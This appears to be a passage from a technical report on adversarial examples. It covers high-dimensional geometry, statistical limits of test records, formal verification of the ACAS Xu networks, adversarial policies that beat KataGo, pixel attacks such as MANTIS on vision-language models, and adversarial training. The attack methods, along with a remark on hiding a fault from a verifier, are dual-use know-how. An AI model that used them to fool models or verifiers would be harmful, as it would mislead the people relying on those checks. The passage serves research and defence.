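AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. These rates may overstate how well the errors transfer. If AlexNet and ResNet-50 also misclassify about 97% of random poses, most of this agreement would occur anyway.

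Madan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks on every pose. The objects and networks differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, accuracies of 58% to 82% suggest that training on a wide range of poses removes many errors on unusual poses but leaves others close to images that the network classifies correctly.

Newer models also depend on viewpoint. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested nine general-purpose image models, including CLIP and SigLIP, for unstable viewpoints, where a slight camera movement greatly changes the model's internal representation of the object. Some were accidental views, in which the camera's alignment hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen from the side. Most of the others were uncommon views. On video frames of real objects, CLIP was right 78.6% of the time from stable viewpoints, 68.5%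 from uncommon ones and 48.4% from accidental ones.

The sets of views classed as accidental overlapped moderately between models, averaging 0.52 (1 would be complete overlap), but the sets classed as uncommon hardly overlapped, at 0.12. A carmaker therefore could not reuse one model's list of bad viewpoints for another. CLIP was trained on 400 million images scraped from the internet, so it is impossible to tell which of these views were inside its training distribution.

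Lighting and camera position also cause errors in other recent systems. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes an attack that realistically relights a scene until models such as OpenCLIP misclassify it. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of models that control robots from camera images fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera moved. Those camera positions differed from the ones in training, so the tests measured performance under shifted conditions rather than errors inside the training distribution.

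### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

An accurate model can have errors near most of its inputs only if a very small set of errors lies close to almost every input. This is impossible in two dimensions but normal in high dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They used two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network that has to decide which sphere a point is on.

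A network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Nearly all points are therefore very close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. A cap around the north pole that contains 1% of the sphere's surface reaches down to a height of only 0.104 above the equator.

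A cap is also the best case for the model. Of all error regions with the same area, it is the one that is farthest from the other points on average. Gilmer and colleagues used this to prove a limit that holds for any model, however its errors are arranged. If $p$ is the accuracy on the inner sphere and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

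Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.22 for an error rate of 3 in 10 million, so making errors about 33,000 times rarer only roughly doubles the limit. In the three network designs tested, errors were about as far away as the error rates allowed.

Such errors can still be avoided. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that makes no errors if all 500 of its coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did. After training on one million, more than 300 were outside the range, yet 20 million random tests found no errors because the effects of the wrong coefficients averaged out. When the researchers started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further, its average loss fell but errors reappeared. This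 can happen because training reduces average loss, which does not rule out rare errors.

### A flat boundary in Gaussian noise

Copies of a photograph with random noise added lie very nearly on a sphere, although photographs themselves do not. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this to predict how close errors should be to real images.

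The earlier example of sensor noise and a flat boundary follows their argument. If the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 per value, a typical noisy copy of a 224 by 224 photograph is $388\sigma$, or 38.8, from the original. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many dimensions there are. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the boundary must therefore be at distance

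$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

from the original photograph. The last column of the table is for a linear recogniser with weights of equal size, like the one in the earlier example.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Share of values an attacker must change by one brightness step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 31% |
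| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 39% |

Even if a model misclassifies only one in a million noisy copies of a photograph, its nearest error is about 80 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. Reducing the error rate in noise from one in 100 to one in a million only increases the distance from the photograph to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.48.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one example, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found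 one at 0.189. When the attack could use any wrong label, it found a much closer error, at 0.024.

Whatever shape the error region has, even if its boundary is not flat, a theorem about Gaussian noise guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within the distance $d$ of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean photograph at their centre, and few of the noisy copies would pass for clear daylight frames, because noise of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps and looks like heavy grain. The evidence for clean photographs therefore comes from the experiment.

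Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original inputs than we should expect from a model that makes some errors in noise. Their result doesn't explain why models make so many errors in noise that people tolerate easily.

### Are nearby errors inevitable?

Some theorists have gone further and tried to prove that every classifier must have errors near most of its inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did so for images in the unit cube, the set of all arrays with values from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either already misclassified, or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of an array that gets a different label, with probability at least

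$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This version corrects the exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The proof resembles the one for spheres. In high dimensions, any region that fills half of the cube is close to almost every other point in the cube.

$U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, so it measures how tightly the images of the class are packed. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and at a distance of 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. For a 224 by 224 photograph, a distance of 1 is less than one brightness step per value.

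No real class is spread evenly through the cube, because such a class would consist of visual static. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy by fitting a box around each class and calculating the box's volume. It used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from image generators. For seed photographs with 27,648 values, the average volume was about $e^{-2.91n}$, where $n$ is the number of values. That makes $U$ at least $e^{80{,}000}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 160, which is close to the greatest possible distance in that cube, 166, between an all-black and an all-white image.

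The estimate is rough because most of the images used to make it are flipped, cropped or filtered copies of a few hundred originals. But the theorem would apply at a distance of 10 only if the exponent were more than 200 times too large.

Shafahi and colleagues recognized this exception and called the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data and on what an attacker may do. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalized the exception in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that a classifier can resist perturbations of a given size only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small part of the space. If every class is concentrated this way and the classes are far enough apart, such a classifier must exist. They point out that people classify natural images quite robustly, so the general theorems cannot fully describe the classification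 of photographs. Their proof does not show how to find such a classifier by training.

### Real models do worse than the geometry requires

If geometry were the main cause of adversarial examples, real models would be about as robust as their error rates allow, as the networks trained on the spheres were. Researchers have tested this for photographs by estimating the greatest robustness possible for a model with a given error rate.

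Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, looked for a region that contains 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and has as few others as possible near it. A hypothetical model that was wrong only inside that region would have an error rate of 5%. An attacker with a max-norm budget of 8/255 could raise that rate to only 6.3%. An earlier method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had put the rate under attack at 18.1%, which was still well below that of the best trained models of the time.

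Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an error region that covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network's errors were an average distance of only 1.3 away, even though its error rate was slightly lower, at 0.7%.

These regions are hypothetical, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that a model with errors placed so favorably may be impossible to learn. Still, the measurements show that the arrangement of the photographs does not force errors to be as close as they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

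The effect of image resolution also suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the trained network. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging a digit image by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best possible robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Yet networks trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool on the enlarged digits.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* found the same tendency in real pictures. It compared the most robust models at 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels by measuring how large a perturbation had to be to fool them 90% of the time. At the higher resolution, the mean squared change per value was smaller by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for generated images. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total Euclidean distance rose by a factor of roughly 2.6 for the food photographs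 and 1.3 for the generated images. Higher resolution makes an attack harder to see, which is what matters to an attacker, but it does not bring the nearest error closer in Euclidean distance.

Other theorists now study particular kinds of network rather than all classifiers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers networks with random weights and cites similar proofs for trained two-layer networks. Such results, like the explanations based on fragile or overlapping features, fit the measurements better because they attribute the errors to the network as well as to the input space.

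The geometry therefore explains how rare errors can be close to almost every input, but not why trained networks' errors are as close as they are. This is fairly good news for the carmaker, because better training could in principle push the errors further away.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a model makes no errors on $n$ independent test images. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

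$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no errors on $n$ randomly drawn test inputs, its true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that a model errs less than once in a million inputs, an engineer therefore needs about three million tests without an error.

The tests also have to be independent, and frames from a moving car are not. Suppose the carmaker tests the recogniser on a million frames from about 33,000 approaches to stop signs, 30 frames each, and finds no errors. If the recogniser tends to get the frames of one approach all right or all wrong, the effective number of tests is closer to 33,000, and the bound is about 9 failures per 100,000 approaches. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day, that would allow up to 180 missed signs a day.

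A perfect record on independent tests does not show how close the nearest error is. By this rule, the network that passed 20 million tests on the two spheres has an error rate below 1.5 in 10 million, yet it has errors at a distance of 0.18 from typical points. It would produce the same test report as the simpler network with all 500 coefficients in the right range, which has no errors.

Testing noisy copies of a photograph helps a little, but only on the assumption that the boundary is flat. If the recogniser is right on all 10,000 copies with noise of 0.1 per value, its error rate in that noise is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would put a flat boundary at least 0.34 from the photograph. To raise that distance to 0.48, the carmaker would need to test three million copies of every photograph without an error. If the boundary is not flat, a thin sliver of errors could extend right up to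 the photograph and contain almost none of the noisy copies.

Searching for errors is much more efficient than sampling, because an attack targets the model's weaknesses. But a search that finds no errors may have missed some. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, and they warned that this did not prove there were none. On the similar task with two boxes of numbers, Madan and colleagues designed a search that found errors in as few as five dimensions.

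## Three kinds of domain: five sensor readings, a Go board, any image

The stop-sign specification is vague in places, for example about which signs count as "fully visible". If loose wording were the main source of errors inside a specification, a model with an exactly stated domain should make few such errors. Aircraft collision avoidance and the game of Go both have exact domains. Chatbots that accept any picture are at the other extreme.

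### Five numbers from an aircraft's sensors

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early design stored these choices in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

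Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even a clean record of that length would not rule out errors between the tested cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead proved statements about every input in a region. One of their properties has this form:

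$$\rho \ge \rho_0,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge v_0,\quad v_{\text{int}} \le v_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_{\text{clear}} \le c$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance, $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, $y_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other letters are constants. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold. The conditions on the left describe a region with infinitely many inputs. A verifier searches for an input that meets those conditions and breaks the one on the right. It either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists, which proves the property.

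### Two cases for every unit

Such a network mostly adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights, but it also has 300 ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with 0. Without these units, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, could answer the question quickly. But each unit has an active case and an inactive case, so 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

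Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, delays choosing between the cases. It represents each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. Their worked example is a network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units, which receive $x$ and $-x$. The network adds the units' outputs, and the problem is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce a total of at least 0.5.

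1. The algorithm starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The sum must still hold, so the value coming out of the first unit becomes 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which is impossible. The algorithm raises the value going in to 0.5.
4. This value equals $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5, and the second unit receives −0.5 and passes on 0.

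Everything is now consistent, so the answer is yes. The algorithm never had to consider a unit's two cases separately, which it does only after repairing the same unit five times. Fixing one unit's case also narrows the range of values that can reach other units, and if a unit's range lies entirely above or below 0, only one case remains for that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units into cases settled all the others. The algorithm is still very slow in the worst case, because the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

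### 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them, for 171 combinations of property and network in all. They proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. The property in the formula above held on 41 networks, and the check timed out on 4, after about 110 hours of computing. Two other properties cover situations with an intruder directly ahead, and the proofs show that none of the 42 networks tested will ever advise "clear of conflict" in those situations.

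Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the error was in the property. The remaining counterexample was a real fault, in which one network's output differed from the lookup table when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

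An exactly specified domain of only five sensor readings did not prevent adversarial examples either. Katz and colleagues picked five arbitrary input points for one network and tested whether small changes to the readings could alter its advisory. At two of the points, changing each reading by at most 0.05 could alter it. At the other three, they proved that even changes of up to 0.1 per reading could not.

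The proofs cover only the properties that someone wrote down. They do not show that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, and Katz and colleagues left that proof for future work. The size of the input region was also already a problem. One of the timeouts was for the property that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, a condition that covers much of the input domain.

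### When rounding breaks a proof

A proof about a network is usually a proof about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common double-precision format, which keeps about 16 significant digits, $10^{16} + 1$ rounds to $10^{16}$. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0 \qquad\qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1$$

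If a sum like this decided which advisory a network gives, a verifier that adds in one order could prove a property that the aircraft's software violates by adding in the other order. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights this large, but someone could insert them to hide a fault from a verifier. In a normal network, the danger arises when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin. If the violation is smaller than the verifier's accumulated rounding error, the verifier can miss it and report a proof.

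Katz and colleagues used double precision because arithmetic with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one type and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. They acknowledge that these checks and rebuilds make the results more trustworthy but do not guarantee them. For stronger assurance, they suggested replaying the solution in exact arithmetic or having the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. An exact proof about the ideal network would still not apply to the software that runs on the aircraft unless it also accounted for that software's rounding.

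### From 300 units to image networks

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, and the ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark for them. Image networks are harder to verify. The landmark 2012 image classifier had about 650,000 units, more than 2,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the 2017 algorithm to provide a verification framework for convolutional networks, a standard design for images. It still describes the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the method's potential for real-world networks, not as routine practice.

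The number of inputs matters as well as the number of units. With five inputs, an engineer could test a grid of 100 values per input, or 10 billion points, and would need a proof only for the gaps between them. A small photograph has 150,528 inputs, too many for such a grid, so most proofs about image networks cover a small neighbourhood of one image at a time.

### A superhuman program and a ring of stones

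Go has a much larger domain than ACAS Xu, but it is defined just as exactly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A short program can check whether a move is legal and who has won a finished game. There are roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, and the rules determine exactly which of them are legal.

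KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent started with random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones with more search. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way the opponent did.

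Their first opponent exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass and end the game while a few of the opponent's hopeless stones were still on the board. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones, which would have given KataGo the win. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained to use, the stones counted, so KataGo was wrong by the formula, and it lost 99.9% of the time when it used no search. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely.

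When the researchers repeated the training against KataGo with that rule in place, the new opponent found a weakness that is harder to excuse. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo now has a ring-shaped group in danger of capture, and it fails to save the ring despite many chances. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

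This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a move takes more than an hour on good home hardware. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the attacking program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

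People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the ring against several other leading programs.

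A likely cause is that rings are rare. In a comment on the online post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network learned a simple local method of counting a group's adjacent empty points, in which information passes between neighbouring stones. That method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would rarely penalise it. On a ring, the information could circle back and make the count wrong. The developer was more than 70% confident in the general idea. If it is right, the ring resembles the January stop sign in that both meet every rule, but the training data contained almost nothing like them.

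### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo could be repaired. They wanted a program that never loses through a blunder a human would avoid, and that an attacker could not beat using little compute. Three defences had these results against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
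|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training (December 2023 network) | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, with more training (May 2024 network) | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
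| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, began from positions with a ring under attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later networks, with the results in the table. More search helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536.

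The "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, leads KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. KataGo blunders even though the relevant part of the specification is in its network's input, which marks every move this rule makes illegal.

In the nine-round defence, each new version of the program learned to beat the latest attacker, and each new attacker then learned to beat that version. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, defeated it. This attacker did poorly when the program searched more deeply, as the table shows, so the defence did make a reliable attack harder. To people, the variants of the ring look much alike and are equally easy to defend against, but what the program learned about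 one variant did not carry over well to the next.

The vision transformer tested the developer's explanation. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it has less need for a purely local method, but it still lost to the ring. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause and that self-play training is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a transformer can still learn a local shortcut if the training games reward it.

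Later work has not settled the matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that alternating convolutional and transformer layers cut the attack's measured success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 existing games by the original attacker, however, and defending against a fixed attack was never the difficult part. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs. By September 2026, the KataGo project had moved its training to transformer models, but nobody appears to have published a test of these models against a newly trained attacker.

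### Models that accept any image

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. People give such models holiday photographs, invoices, X-rays and screenshots, so any image is a valid input under the specification, including a perturbed photograph.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FusionAudit*, attacked 18 open-weight models, including recent ones from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other pictures, most of them artworks and celebrity portraits. The max-norm budget was 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

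The paper compares three attacks that alter pixels. The first moves the model's internal representation of the image away from that of the original. The second lowers the probability of the whole correct answer. The third, MANTIS, is the paper's own method and relies on these models writing an answer piece by piece. If the correct answer is "1998" and the chosen wrong one is "1995", MANTIS concentrates on the point where the two differ rather than on the whole answer.

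The last column below gives the minimum share of correct answers that at least one of the three attacks turned into errors, calculated from the reported overlaps. The true share may be higher.

| Model | Correct on unaltered images | Broken by the whole-answer attack | Broken by MANTIS | Broken by at least one pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.7% | 82.0% | 94.8% | at least 94.8% |
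| Gemma3-12B | 73.6% | 35.7% | 69.5% | at least 69.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 62.7% | 46.7% | 72.4% | at least 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.1% | 45.4% | 59.0% | at least 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.5% | 41.6% | 56.6% | at least 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 38.3% | 39.2% | at least 52.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B was the most resistant of the 18 models to MANTIS. It answered 82.7% of the questions correctly on unaltered images, but MANTIS broke at least 52.6% of those correct answers, leaving a robust accuracy of at most about 39%. Resistance improved with each generation of the Qwen family at similar sizes, but some of the apparent robustness of newer models came from poorly targeted attacks. Gemma3-12B was the second most robust model under the whole-answer attack, yet MANTIS broke almost twice as many of its answers as that attack did.

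A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is not necessarily more resistant to adversarial attack. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on the unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the perturbations were large.

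These experiments measured wrong answers to specific questions, not free descriptions of a scene. Two thirds of the questions in the 18-model test were about charts and documents, where misreading a few characters is enough to cause an error. The results were similar for artworks and portraits, though, so the weakness is not confined to text. The attacks also need the model's gradients, which usually only its owner has. The figures therefore come from fairly small models with public weights and do not show how often the largest commercial models would fail.

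### Size, formulas and exclusions

| | ACAS Xu network | Go program | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the domain | five numbers within fixed ranges | about $10^{172}$ states | every possible image, with any question |
| What the specification excludes | readings outside the ranges | illegal positions and moves | nothing |
| Correct behaviour as a formula | for some important properties | for a finished game, but not usably for a single move | no |
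| What researchers established | proofs and counterexamples for whole regions | repeated defeats by new attackers | wrong answers to most or many perturbed images |

Go shows that adversarial examples can occur even when the domain is precisely specified. Its specification has no unclear cases, yet KataGo loses from legal positions that an amateur would handle correctly. The comparison cannot show how much each difference in the table matters, because the three systems differ in several ways at once. For example, a Go attacker can steer a game over hundreds of moves, while a perturbed photograph is a single input.

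A precise specification gives a verifier something to check. The ACAS Xu properties could be proved because someone could write both the region and the required output as inequalities, and because the networks were small. In Go, the region is just as clear, but the correct move is the one a perfect player would choose, which nobody can compute for most positions. A verifier could still check narrower rules, such as never filling a particular kind of point, if the program were small enough. For a vision-language model, each question in a test set has a correct answer, but no formula gives the correct answer for every image.

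The carmaker's recogniser is closer to the vision-language model than to ACAS Xu. Its specification excludes many images, but it does so by describing scenes in words, and no one knows how to write "a fully visible stop sign in clear daylight" as inequalities on 150,528 numbers. The braking software is a better candidate for proof because its only inputs might be the distance to the sign and the car's speed. The carmaker could prove that the software brakes in time for every permitted combination of the two, provided the recogniser has reported the sign.

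## What robust training and robustness proofs cover

The carmaker cannot write its recogniser's domain as inequalities, so nobody can prove that the recogniser is right on every permitted frame. As weaker alternatives, the carmaker can train the recogniser on photographs altered by attacks and measure how often attacks still succeed, or prove that the recogniser's answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of one particular photograph.

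### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers its average loss on attacked versions of those images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

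The inner maximum is the highest loss $J$ that any change $\delta$ within the budget can cause for a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$. Finding it means attacking the current model as strongly as possible within that budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over all photographs, and the outer minimum means that training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average as low as possible.

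An engineer attacks each batch of training photographs with projected gradient descent, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. The attack has to run again for every batch, because perturbations that fooled an earlier version of the model may no longer work. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that a training step with a typical ten-step attack takes nine times the usual computation.

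If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the worst-case loss on a photograph were close to zero, no permitted change to that photograph could fool the model. Projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum. To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different perturbations, but nearly all caused about the same loss. Other attacks that rely on gradients are therefore unlikely to find anything much worse, although a rare, isolated perturbation could still cause a much higher loss.

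Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests that this happens because the model has to give up non-robust features, which help it classify unaltered photographs. The model also needs to be larger, because a boundary that stays well away from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of the test images correctly under their strongest attacks, and their best network for handwritten digits classified 89% correctly. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

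### Defences that blocked attacks but left the errors

Many other defences from those years looked effective only because they made gradients useless to an attacker. Suppose the carmaker rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying a frame. A slight change to a value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so nearly every slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The misclassified images still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the slopes as if the rounding step were absent. This works because rounding barely changes the picture.

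*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some altered the input at random, and the researchers got around these by averaging the gradients over the random choices, as in expectation over transformation. Others used such long chains of computation that the gradients became too small or too large to use. The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They did not defeat adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly.

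The same paper lists warning signs of a weak evaluation. One is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture with one of a different object. If it fails, the cause is a technical problem with the attack, and the measured robustness is unreliable. Another warning sign is an attack with many small steps that does worse than one with a single step.

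Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of evaluation cannot be automated.

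AutoAttack automates much of the work of testing a defence. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if the model gets it right under all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack has fixed settings and checks automatically whether its attacks have converged, so a defence's designers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the nearest point where the label changes. The fourth doesn't use gradients, so it still works when a defence has made them useless. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

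AutoAttack makes results comparable, but it does not adapt its strategy to each defence, so a specialist could still lower some models' scores.

### Robust accuracy on the public leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each of four tests. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

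| Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
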